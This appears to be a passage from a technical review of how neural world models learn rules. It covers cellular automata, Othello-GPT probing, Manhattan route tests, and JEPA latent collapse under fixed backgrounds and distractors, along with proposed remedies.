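In the lookup above, the white cell with three black neighbours was in one frame and its outcome was in the next, so a network has to combine information from both frames to learn from the example. Guo and Liu made this easy by attaching to each token the 3 by 3 neighbourhood that its cell had in the previous frame, so that each token contains both a situation and what followed it. This added 704 parameters to the two-layer transformer and raised its score on unseen rules from 25.8% to 99.9%.

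The change shows the network both which cells are neighbours and which frames belong together. A second experiment isolated the role of time by keeping the architecture, starting weights and number of parameters the same and varying only the frames from which the network built its memory of past examples. With single frames, the network completed 87.9% of rollouts on unseen rules with position vectors and 15.6% without them. With any set of frames that included both a situation and its outcome, it completed at least 99.8%, with or without position vectors.

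A very small network can succeed if its design pairs each situation with the same cell's next colour. One such transformer, with 2,625 parameters, was perfect on unseen rules in all three runs, while the 6.6-million-parameter transformer was not. But the small network also has an 18-number code for the 18 situations, so the researchers supplied part of the rule's form. The two-layer transformer with added neighbourhoods has no such code, so its score of 99.9% is better evidence that pairing is what the standard models lacked.

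Some forms of the pairing work better than others. When Guo and Liu replaced the two-frame convolution in a diffusion model with the pairing method from their smallest transformer, the score fell from 97.7% to 49.0%.

### Why larger transformers did worse

From the smallest transformer to the largest, average accuracy was 25.8%, 85.6%, 37.3% and 52.7%. Guo and Liu had predicted that it would rise with the transformer's width. The averages combine runs that start to use the evidence within the first 18,000 training steps with runs that never do and stay at 4.1%. The largest transformer's three runs scored 4.1%, 84.7% and 69.2%.

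The random seed doesn't determine whether a run succeeds, since one seed that succeeded in a short run of the largest model failed in a longer one. Depth and width increased together in these models, so the results can't separate their effects. Even without the failed run, the largest transformer would average 77%, below the four-layer one, so failed runs explain only part of the decline. All the standard transformers had access to the necessary evidence, but adding parameters did not make them use it reliably.

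### When the frames do not contain the answer

At the fourth level, the model needs a row of the table for which it has no example. It can still infer the row because every rule at this level gives white and black cells opposite outcomes when three or four of their neighbours are black. If the frames show that a white cell with three black neighbours turns black, a black cell with three black neighbours must turn white. The model has to learn this pattern from other rules during training.

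| Model | Unseen rules | Evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers, with added neighbourhoods | 99.9 | 73.2 |
| Smallest transformer, one lookup | 100 | 42.2 |
| Smallest transformer, four lookups | 100 | 99.5 |
| Convolutional network with two-frame convolution | 99.7 | 98.8 |

The smallest transformer does a single lookup for past examples that match the present situation, and it predicts perfectly when a match exists and at chance otherwise. A network that does four lookups in a row solves the problem, but it also needed a training loss that gave extra weight to the rare cells where the pattern matters. The convolutional network tallies all the outcomes it has observed, so it can use the opposite colour's row directly.

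A model that only retrieves precedents can therefore produce perfect rollouts on unseen rules. A model that gets the fourth level right has also learned something about how the rules vary, and can predict the outcome of a situation it has not observed. Training examples that require such predictions were important, but they occur naturally in about one sequence in 5,000. Guo and Liu raised their share to 10% of each training batch.

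### Finishing one frame before starting the next

The diffusion model failed even on the Game of Life. It removes the noise from all eight future frames together, so it has to compute later frames from earlier ones that are still changing. With what Guo and Liu call causal freezing, the model instead finishes the first frame and keeps it fixed while generating the second. This raised an eight-layer diffusion model's share of perfect Game of Life rollouts from 42.2% to 99.9%, with the same weights and number of passes through the network.

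Since the weights did not change, the network must already have contained the one-step rule. A failed rollout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, because the method of generating the rollout can cause the failure. When the eight-layer model generated all frames together, the share of perfect frames fell from 99% at the fourth frame to 54% at the fifth. With four layers, the sharp fall came one frame earlier, which suggests that a network can apply the rule only a limited number of times in one pass. The 42.2% may also overstate the model's ability, because some boards had stopped changing.

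Freezing does not help a network that cannot infer the rule. On unseen rules, the same eight-layer design completed about 16% of rollouts without freezing and 11% with it. The score of a more structured diffusion model, which stores situations with their outcomes, rose from 4.5% to 27.9% when only the generation order changed, and to 99.4% after training that matched the new order.

Freezing hardly helped in billiards. In a simulation of three balls that move at constant velocity on a wrapped grid, the model scored 99.2% without freezing and 100% with it. A ball's position eight steps ahead follows directly from its present position and velocity, so the intermediate frames are unnecessary. Freezing helped more when balls could collide. In a version where balls that land on the same cell disappear, 26 test sequences had their first collision in the predicted frames. The model completed 82%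 of them without freezing and all of them with it. The sample is small, but the errors appear at collisions, where one would expect them.

Small experiments on continuous systems gave mixed results. Freezing reduced the error by about 6% for a wave that steepens and increased it by about 6% for one that only drifts and spreads. Guo and Liu also simulated a ring of beads joined by springs and varied which beads could exchange information in the network. The error was 0.033 with the true neighbours, 0.058 with mostly false ones and 0.036 with all pairs. Including the true neighbours therefore reduced the error substantially, but excluding distant beads reduced it only slightly. A simulator that used average spring constants did about as well, so the experiment does not show that the network learned the law.

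### A transformer that learns the neighbourhood

*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from transformers with only two layers, also on cellular automata with a new hidden rule in each sequence. In the two-dimensional version, the grid is 6 by 6 and a cell's next colour depends on the exact arrangement of colours in five cells: itself and the ones above, below, left and right. Each test sequence first showed all 32 possible arrangements, and neither the test rules nor their colour-swapped versions appeared in training. The transformers predicted between 99.99% and 100% of cells correctly in rollouts.

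The network learned its position vectors from scratch, so its design did not specify which cells were neighbours. Kazemian and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for the task. The first layer gathers the cells that affect a given cell, and the second finds earlier cells with the same arrangement and copies what followed them. This extends the "induction head", a mechanism in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word after it.

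An ablation supports this account of the trained networks. Accuracy fell when Kazemian and colleagues blocked either the first layer's attention to the relevant neighbours or the second layer's attention to the matching examples. Blocking the same number of random cells had little effect, so the networks use the cells that the causal rule uses.

Some of their rules were random, so an arrangement fixed only the probability of each colour. The best forecast then comes from counting. If an arrangement has occurred eight times and black followed six times, and all probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of black next time is

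(6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.7

The networks' forecasts diverged from this ideal by less than 0.005 nats in every setting. They had learned from the training data which cells matter, and they estimated from each new sequence how those cells matter.

These results seem to contradict the 25.8% that Guo and Liu found for a two-layer transformer. The scoring explains little of the difference, because 99.99% accuracy per cell would still give about 98.6% perfect rollouts over the 144 cells of a two-dimensional rollout if errors were independent. Training and network size are more likely reasons. Kazemian and colleagues' network processed about 250 million sequences and used vectors of 1,024 numbers, while Guo and Liu's processed about 20 million and used vectors of 64. Guo and Liu's rules also require the network to count eight neighbours. Guo and Liu conclude that attention can represent these rules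 but does not learn them reliably.

Kazemian and colleagues also prove that attention scores based only on distance in the sequence cannot single out the right neighbours when the edges wrap around. On a ring of 16 cells, one prediction requires a higher score for the token 2 places back than for the one 31 places back, and another requires the reverse. The proof does not cover standard rotary encoding, but Guo and Liu observed the same difficulty at the border of their grid.

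### Othello-GPT

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known symbolic test of world models by training a transformer called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. In Othello, each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can change squares some distance away. The names of the squares don't indicate which ones are adjacent.

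*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of Othello-GPT's predicted moves were legal. Researchers could use probes to read the state of every square from the network's internal activity. When they changed this internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the network was using the information. Next-move prediction can therefore produce a usable representation of the state, but these experiments don't show whether the network also applies the rules consistently.

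### Routes through Manhattan

A high share of legal predictions doesn't necessarily show that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random stores nothing about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. It scores well because the test rarely depends on the state, and a program that copies the previous frame can score well on video prediction for the same reason.

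They therefore designed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should allow a continuation that is legal from only one of those states after the sequence that leads there, and reject it after the other. Both tests use continuations several steps long, because two states can have the same legal next moves but different legal moves later.

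The main experiment used Manhattan's streets, which have 4,580 intersections. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on lists of directions such as "north" and "east", each beginning with a starting point and a destination. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks. Almost every turn that either transformer predicted was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the internal activity of each at least 91% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

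| Training routes | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first two columns of scores run from 0 to 1. The last three give the share of routes that were valid when random legal turns replaced none, 10% or 75% of the network's own turns. The network trained on shortest routes could find the best route between two places, but it almost always failed to recover when 10% of its turns were replaced.

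Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across the city. Occasional errors do not explain this, because true routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

The random walks gave better results probably because they include turns that no efficient driver would make. This agrees with the theorems that require varied actions. The same study found a similar contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games still played almost perfectly when researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on championship games failed at once and did not treat different openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. The two versions had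 scored about the same on earlier tests.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues (2025) applied their inductive-bias probe to Othello by retraining networks on small sets of boards randomly labelled 0 or 1. A transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 for giving the same label to different games that reached the same board, while a transformer without that training scored 0.708. Learning the game therefore did not help the transformer, though it did help the four other architectures they tested.

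Training on moves also made all five architectures worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer's score on this measure fell from 0.843 to 0.624. This seems to be because the networks group boards by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often placed discs wrongly but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

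This grouping follows from the training objective, which rewards only correct next moves. It is also a kind of partial causal knowledge, because the legal moves depend on the rules and the board. But two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later, so a network that treated them as identical could not keep playing correctly. Probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT's activations, which suggests that the network also keeps the information that distinguishes such boards. The 2025 result shows that networks do not necessarily use this information when they learn something new.

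### Changed rules and scrambled squares

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each transformer on two games at once. One pair consisted of ordinary Othello and Othello with every square renamed at random, which resembles a fixed permutation of pixels. The network trained on this pair learned the structure of the board independently of the names. The directions that encoded the two boards initially had a similarity of only 0.03, but after a single rotation it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Rotating the internal activity in the middle of an ordinary game also made the network predict the right moves for the renamed game.

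In another pair, the rules differed. One variant flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and another removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The network used much the same internal board for both games in each pair. Chawla and colleagues could change a disc on that internal board during one game with a probe trained on the other game, almost as well as with the game's own probe. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and a few middle layers determined which game's rules the network applied to these openings.

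Othello-GPT still breaks the rules at times. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes can distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. The size of the change in the network's activity from move to move can also be used to tell which of two moves, one legal and one illegal, is the illegal one, with about 68% accuracy. Cao and colleagues did not change the activity to test whether it causes the violations.

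They also describe earlier work that traced part of the rule to individual components. One neuron responds when a move traps discs, then updates the internal board. The researchers who found it called the network's method a "bag of heuristics". Many narrow heuristics can still come close to the causal rule in practice if together they give the right update in nearly every position, although they may fail in unusual ones.

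### Causes that ignore distance

In cellular automata, cells affect only their neighbours, so causal structure and locality coincide. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) separates the two in an environment loosely based on chemistry. Each image shows several coloured shapes on a 5 by 5 grid. An agent chooses a shape and sets its colour, and other shapes may then change colour with probabilities that depend on a hidden causal graph. The distance between two shapes does not affect whether one influences the other, and in one version the shapes appear in new places in every episode.

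The researchers can choose the graph. In a chain of five shapes, each affects the next, so changing the first can alter all the others. In a "collider" graph, several shapes affect a single one, so acting on one shape changes at most one other. Each action is an intervention, and the agent chose its actions at random during training.

Ke and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with two kinds of model that represent each object separately: graph neural networks, which consider all pairs of objects, and modular networks, which can also learn influences that run in only one direction. Modular networks did best on almost every graph. Chains were harder than colliders for all the models. This may be partly because predicting that colours stay the same helps more with colliders, where at least three of five shapes keep their colour after any action.

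A second environment tests a physical rule that also depends on a hidden property, the weight of each block. A heavy block can push a lighter one but not the reverse. The modular networks' score for identifying the correct state ten steps ahead fell from above 90 with three blocks to 50 with five. Prediction scores were again a poor guide to usefulness, since many models that scored fairly well on one-step or multi-step prediction did only slightly better than random actions when an agent used them to reach a goal.

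The main tests used the same hidden graph as training. A good score therefore shows that a model has learned one set of causal links from many interventions, as the convolutional network learned the Game of Life, but not that it could work out a new graph from a few observations. Guo and Liu set that harder task with their unseen rules.

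## Noise: unpredictable, constant and slowly changing

In the tasks so far, most of what changed in the input obeyed the rule the model had to learn. Real recordings also contain camera noise, patterned tablecloths and ceiling fans. How much these disturb a latent world model depends mainly on how predictable they are. Camera noise is different in every frame, so earlier frames don't help predict it. A tablecloth may differ between recordings but stays the same within each one, which makes it trivial to predict. A fan keeps moving, but its motion is easy to extrapolate.

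### Videos of pure noise

When every pixel gets a new random value in every frame, the best possible forecast is the average, which has an error of 1 on the scale used earlier for white noise. Pure noise is therefore a useful check on an experiment. If a model's error on new noise videos is clearly below 1, either information is leaking or the metric is flawed. Information can leak through overlapping inputs. If an encoder stores two frames in each latent, the latent for frames 1 and 2 shares frame 2 with the latent for frames 2 and 3, so a model can reach an error of 0.5 without forecasting anything. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, avoid this in their experiments with pendulum videos by predicting the next non-overlapping pair of frames from the current pair. The metric is flawed if, for example, it compares the model with a single average for the whole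 frame when some pixels are brighter on average than others. A model can then get an error below 1 by forecasting each pixel's own average.

Errors measured on latents need another check, because an encoder can lower them by shrinking the latents. On pure noise, an encoder that processes one frame at a time can lower them only this way, so a very low latent error there is a sign of collapse. Dividing the error by the latents' variance reveals the shrinking, unless the variance is zero.

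When a video contains both fresh noise and something predictable, latent prediction has an advantage over reconstruction. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* tested this with observations of 102 numbers, of which 100 were fresh noise and two changed at each step by exactly the amount of the action. All the numbers had about the same variance, so the reconstruction objective did not favour the predictable pair. The paper compared an encoder trained on this objective with one trained on a contrastive loss, which rewards picking the true next latent from a set of alternatives. With latents of 100 numbers, the contrastive encoder's errors for the predictable pair and for the next latent were about 100 times smaller than the reconstruction encoder's. The contrastive encoder reconstructed the observation very poorly, but only because it had dropped the noise.

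### The moving dot

Sobal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* that constant noise has the opposite effect. Their videos have 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels and show a blurred dot in a square. Each action moves the dot by up to 14% of the square's width. They overlaid the dot with either uniform noise, with an independent random value for every pixel, or a small photograph. The overlay either changed with every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos.

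The experiment used two JEPAs. One was trained with VICReg, a penalty that keeps the variance of each latent coordinate above a threshold and the correlations between coordinates low. The other was trained with a contrastive loss called SimCLR. After training on a million videos, each model received the first frame and the 16 actions of a new video, and a linear probe estimated the dot's position from the predicted latents.

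Both JEPAs worked well without noise and with changing noise. They failed with fixed noise of either type, even though Sobal and colleagues had tuned their settings separately for each type and level of noise. A model trained to reconstruct the frames, tuned in the same way, coped with both changing and fixed noise until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. With settings chosen for noise-free videos, however, it failed under changing uniform noise, while the JEPAs did not.

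A further experiment replaced the noise with two extra dots. The actions move one dot, another moves unpredictably, and the third stays still during each video but changes position between videos. The table gives the root-mean-square error in each dot's position, as a fraction of the square's width.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
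| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The VICReg model found the stationary dot but did worse than an untrained network on the controlled one. Lack of space can't explain this, because the latent has 512 numbers and the stationary dot's position takes up only two. SimCLR's error was 0.193 on both moving dots, close to the 0.180 that a network trained on the true positions achieved for the random dot. This suggests that SimCLR stored roughly where the moving dots started but did not use the actions to update the controlled dot's position.

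### Why a constant feature wins

The failure follows from how the two parts of the training objective treat a constant. Let b be the brightness of one background pixel, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across videos. If the encoder outputs z(t) = b for every frame, then z(t+1) is also b, and a predictor that copies its input is always right:

prediction loss = (b − b)² = 0

In the LeJEPA proof, each coordinate adds 2(1 − correlation) to the loss, so a coordinate that stays constant over time adds nothing. This encoder also satisfies the collapse penalty, which measures how latents vary across a batch of videos, because b differs between videos with a variance of 1. With uniform noise, the encoder can fill each further coordinate with another pixel that is independent of the first. The whole objective then reaches its minimum with latents that contain no information about the dot.

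The shortcut requires the background to differ between videos. If every video had the same background, an encoder that recorded only the background would give every frame the same latent, and the collapse penalty would be large. An ablation can test this by training one model on videos that all share a patterned background and another on videos that each have a different one. Copying the last frame gives the same error on both datasets, so they are equally smooth in time.

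The derivation shows that training could leave only the background in the latent, but not that it must. The dot's next position follows exactly from its present position and the action, so an encoder that recorded the position could also reach zero prediction loss. The latent probably ends up with only the background because copying is easier to learn than combining a position with an action.

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) observed LeWorldModel losing information in this way. They trained it on a simple game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti, and probed the latents during training. After about 5,000 steps, the probe's error for the dinosaur's position had fallen to about 0.1, on a scale where guessing the average gives 1. By 20,000 steps the error was back at 1.0, but this was not visible in the training loss. Features that change more slowly, such as the colour of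 the sky and the player's remaining lives, stayed readable.

### The same failure in LeWorldModel

In November 2026, *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* reported a replication of the fixed-noise failure with LeWorldModel, on simulated videos of a robot arm. It blended one random colour into all the frames of an episode:

new frame = (1 − α)·frame + α·colour

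At α = 0.5, the model learned no dynamics. Linear probes could not recover the position of the arm or a cube from its latents, and a decoder could not reconstruct the scene from its rollouts.

The paper describes the tint as fixed uniform noise, but a tint is only three numbers, whereas the noise in the dot videos had a separate value for each of 784 pixels. The failure therefore doesn't require a complicated background. The evidence comes from one training run per condition, though, and blending in the tint also halves the contrast of the scene. Giving every episode the same grey tint would show how much the lost contrast matters.

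A second model received the scene as a cloud of coloured points. The tint changed the points' colours but not their coordinates. It dominated the slowest-changing directions in the model's latents, but the positions of the arm and the cube were still readable from the other directions.

Karmann and colleagues tested planning with a more realistic background, giving each episode a different crop of a wood texture to imitate a wooden table. LeWorldModel's success rate on PushT fell to 4.0%, from the 96% that Maes and colleagues had reported with the plain background. Its average success rate over four tasks was 20.4%.

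### A formal account

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) proves that no penalty that depends only on the distribution of individual latents, including VICReg and SIGReg, can exclude an encoder that records just the background, provided that the background varies continuously between episodes. Even one random number between 0 and 1 is enough in principle. An encoder could distribute its decimal digits in turn among 192 new, independent numbers and then convert each to a Gaussian. A tint of three numbers can therefore satisfy SIGReg in theory, although a real network would have to find a much simpler way.

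Their second theorem shows that a latent's prediction error can't be lower than the variance that new randomness adds to the latent between frames. Fresh noise adds a lot, so the objective favours dropping it. A background adds none, and an object under the agent's control may also add none if its position and the action fully determine where it goes next.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the three-dot results follow the order that this theorem implies, but that is doubtful for the controlled dot. Its motion has no randomness, so the theorem implies that it should rank equally with the stationary dot, yet the VICReg model lost it as completely as the random dot. They attribute the choice between zero-loss solutions to a bias in how networks train, which the theorem does not cover.

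They also measured the failure on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. They trained fifteen versions of LeWorldModel with different SIGReg weights. These runs applied SIGReg to all the frames in a batch together, which should make it harder for the latents to stay constant, because repeated values make a sample look less Gaussian. Even so, the predictor in every run came to ignore the actions almost completely, and a higher weight only delayed this.

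The usual checks for collapse can miss the problem. In a separate set of experiments on DROID, models with SIGReg had latents that varied in many directions, but without an additional loss term their plans were hardly better than leaving the arm still. A more useful check is the share of the latents' variance that lies within episodes. Zhang and colleagues measured this share in finished runs from the first series and found that it was only about 1%.

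### Distractors that move predictably

A distractor doesn't have to be slow to cause this failure. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the frame at constant speeds of 3 to 18 pixels per step, without covering anything the task needs. Copying the last frame would predict a rectangle's position badly, but two frames are enough to work out its speed.

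The table gives success rates on two tasks with and without the rectangles. SMWM is a JEPA world model that replaces SIGReg with an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains it to recover the action from two successive latents. CF-JEPA divides the latent into two parts. It applies inverse dynamics to one part, discourages information about actions in the other, and plans using only the first.

| Model | Reacher, clean | Reacher, rectangles | PushT, clean | PushT, rectangles |
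|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 86% | 7% | 96% | 1% |
| SMWM | 66% | 10% | 83% | 86% |
| CF-JEPA | 61% | 48% | 78% | 87% |

LeWorldModel failed on both tasks. On Reacher, the number of directions over which its latents effectively spread fell from 48 to about 2. This fits the theory of Zhang and colleagues, which treats a predictably moving distractor the same way as a fixed background. It also fits the two-ball experiment, in which LeWorldModel's latents tracked the ball that moved by itself. These objectives therefore favour whatever is easy to predict, not only what changes slowly, and constants are the easiest to predict.

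Predictability also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. In one of their environments, a distractor moves smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. The lowest level kept the distractor's position, while higher levels increasingly lost it and kept the agent's, probably because a jump is more likely over a longer interval. This filtering did not appear in tasks where everything moved on similar timescales, such as PushT.

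### Slowly changing noise and a different comparison

Gulati and Nemenman studied the range between fresh and fixed noise by letting the noise at each pixel drift. With the average subtracted, it follows

n(t+1) = α·n(t) + √(1 − α²)·(new noise)

The noise is redrawn every frame at α = 0 and stays fixed at α = 1. In between, it stays similar for about −1/ln(α) frames, which is 16 frames when α is 0.94. On the moving-dot videos, the SimCLR model's error rose steadily with this duration and approached chance level when the noise was fixed, and using longer videos didn't reduce it.

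The proposed remedy changes the wrong answers in the contrastive loss, which trains the model to pick the true next latent from a set. The wrong answers usually come from other videos, so the model can identify the true latent by its background. If they come from other moments in the same video, a fixed background can't identify the true latent, and the model has to use something that changes.

With this change, the error under fixed noise stayed close to that of a network trained on the true positions. The method also worked on real videos of a swinging pendulum. When Gulati and Nemenman limited the latent to two numbers, the latents of noise-free videos formed a ring ordered by the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into separate clusters for different videos, and the new comparison restored the ring.

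The method has several limits:

- Each video has to cover a wide range of states, or the wrong answers will look too much like the right one.
- If a motion repeats within a video, the loss pushes apart frames that show the same state.
- Noise that changes over about the length of the video still causes errors, because some of it differs between the right and wrong answers. Longer videos reduce these errors but don't remove them.
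- The experiments cover only contrastive losses, so they don't show how to apply the idea to LeWorldModel.

The new comparison also removes the direct reward for encoding anything constant, including useful constants such as a block's weight. The model should then encode such constants only if they help it predict motion.

### Adding a loss for what changes

Inverse dynamics has the most evidence behind it. If the latents are constant within an episode, they contain no information about individual actions, so the best guess is the average action. With actions scaled to a variance of 1, the squared error is at least 1, unless the background reveals something about the actions. Zhang and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 50 in one experiment, so latents that recorded only the background would add 50 to the objective. On DROID, they scored plans by how closely the arm's path matched an expert's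 (0% for not moving, 100% for a perfect match). With inverse dynamics, the score was 31%. They also needed SIGReg, because without it the latents collapsed at every inverse-dynamics weight they tried. On the wooden tables, inverse dynamics raised LeWorldModel's average success from 20.4% to 77.2%.

But it needs recordings with actions, and it does little to make the model encode anything the agent doesn't control. In the three-dot experiment, it encoded the controlled dot but not the stationary one. In a version of Pong where the agent moves both bats, Karmann and colleagues found that SMWM encoded the bats but not the ball or the score. LeWorldModel with its default settings encoded only the score. A model that doesn't encode the ball can't learn how it bounces off the bats.

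Instead of actions, MotionJEPA uses the difference between successive frames, in which a fixed background cancels out. A second encoder compresses the difference image, and the model has to predict the result from the latents of the two frames. In Pong this preserved the ball, the bats and the score, with errors of at most 0.005. On the wooden tables it reached 81.8%, or 86.4% when combined with inverse dynamics. The extra networks add computation during training but not during planning. Karmann and colleagues tested planning only with fixed backgrounds. The method may protect less well against fresh noise and moving rectangles, which don't cancel when one frame is subtracted from the next.

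CF-JEPA's split latent was the only design in the table that still worked on Reacher with rectangles. Byrd and colleagues suggest that Reacher is hard because the arm is thin and fills little of the image. In clean scenes, however, CF-JEPA's success rate was lower than LeWorldModel's, by 25 percentage points on Reacher and 18 on PushT. The design also assumes that whatever the agent doesn't control never affects what it does control, which is false if a person is working next to the robot.

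The results of SMWM and CF-JEPA on a task with a robot arm and a cube are less impressive than they look. Both succeeded in about 85% of trials despite the rectangles, but success stayed the same even when Byrd and colleagues moved the camera so that the robot was out of view. The planner needs only the goal image because the actions set the gripper's position directly.

Rewarding latents just for changing over time works less well. When Zhang and colleagues tried this at three strengths on DROID, the predictor responded to actions again, but the plans were no better than leaving the arm still. A reward for change can't easily distinguish a moving arm from fresh noise, which changes even more.

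### Keeping reconstruction

In the three-dot experiment, reconstruction was the only self-supervised method that captured both the controlled and the stationary dot. A model that leaves out a dot gets the dot's pixels wrong, so the loss penalizes the omission regardless of the background. The penalty is weak for small objects because they cover few pixels, and the latent also has to store the background.

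*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* combines reconstruction with a loss that rewards predictability. This combination reconstructed the observations with 100 noise values nearly as well as reconstruction alone, and its next-latent error was almost 50 times lower. Predictions also improved on robot videos, especially for unfamiliar robot setups. But the encoder and decoder needed 22 to 35 times as many training updates to reach the same reconstruction quality, depending on the form of the added loss.

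A change to the decoder removes much of this drawback. If the decoder also receives an earlier frame, it can copy the static details, and the latent needs to hold only what has changed. With this change and the same number of updates, the combined method reconstructed as well as standard training, and a linear predictor left about half as large a share of the latents' variance unexplained. This design looks well suited to fixed backgrounds, but the paper's synthetic test uses only fresh noise. The direct evidence that reconstruction works with fixed noise therefore comes mainly from the small dot videos.

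### What the failure implies about learning rules

These results support the regularity explanation for JEPA objectives that combine latent prediction with a penalty on the distribution of latents. The rule for the controlled dot is very simple, since its next position is its current position plus the action, except at the edges of the square. Yet even with the actions and a million videos, training favored features that the models could predict without the rule. Low prediction loss on varied scenes is therefore especially weak evidence of causal learning, because predicting the background alone can produce it.

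The fault lies in what the objective rewards, so the results do not show that these networks are unable to learn rules. On the wooden tables, the same encoder and predictor planned well once training included inverse dynamics. The original objective also works when the background is plain and the same in every episode. The fault affects the encoder first, and if the latent doesn't contain the dot, the predictor cannot learn how the dot moves.

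Fixing the encoder does not guarantee that the predictor learns the right rule. In Pong, MotionJEPA's error for the ball was 0.005 in the encoder's latents but 0.122 after a five-step rollout, though that is still far better than the alternatives.

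## Unseen objects and changed environments

A model that handles varied backgrounds may still fail on a new appearance, a new combination of familiar parts, or new behaviour. A blue square that moves and bounces exactly like the white ball in the video differs only in appearance. If the training videos showed collisions only in open space and walls only with single balls, two balls colliding beside a wall are a new combination. A ball that loses half its speed at every bounce has new behaviour.

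If a model fails on the blue square, its forecast depends on colour or shape, which don't affect the motion here. Failure on the two balls suggests that the model learned whole scenes instead of separate rules for balls and walls.

Failure on new behaviour is harder to interpret, because the frames a model sees don't always contain enough information to predict that behaviour. A ball that moves faster than any in training still obeys the same law, and two frames show its speed, so a model that has learned the law should predict its path. But a ball's free flight doesn't reveal that it will lose half its speed when it hits the wall, so even a perfect model would get the first such bounce wrong. It could learn from that bounce and get the second one right, much as the best networks inferred unseen cellular automaton rules from eight frames.

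### Testing perception and dynamics separately

If a model predicts that the blue square will pass through the wall, either the predictor or the encoder may be at fault.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by encoding a white ball with the same position and speed as the square, then giving the frozen predictor the ball's latents instead of the square's. The square behaves like the ball, so the correct future positions are the same. The researchers also check whether a probe can read the square's position and speed from the square's latents.

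| Probe on the square | Forecast from the ball's latents | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Correct | The encoder does not represent the square properly |
| Works | Correct | The predictor applies its rule only to familiar appearances |
| Either | Wrong | The predictor lacks the rule |

A probe trained on white balls may itself fail on blue squares, so researchers should train another on the new object. They also can't substitute a familiar latent for an object that behaves in a new way, such as a much heavier block, because no familiar latent represents it. They can instead train a predictor on the true state, including mass, and test it on masses outside the training range.

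In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) trained models on data in which an irrelevant variable was closely correlated with the outcome, then reversed the correlation in the test. One remedy they tried was a loss that penalised the model if its forecast changed when only the irrelevant variable did. With the physical state as input, this loss cut the test error by 44% and 55% in two training runs. With latents learned from pixels, a similar penalty made the forecasts less accurate. Resani and Shi traced the problem to a mismatch between distances in the latent space and physical distances, which they could not have found by testing only on the true state.

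### Imitating the nearest training video

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues ran an early large test of whether video models learn physical laws. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on and a ball falling along a parabola. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. The researchers compared the balls' velocities in the generated videos with those in the simulator.

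For constant speed, the largest model that Kang and colleagues tested on all three tasks had a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range. This was almost perfect, since measuring velocities in the true videos already gives an error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Poor perception is an unlikely cause, because they had checked that their fixed video compressor could encode and redraw such videos accurately.

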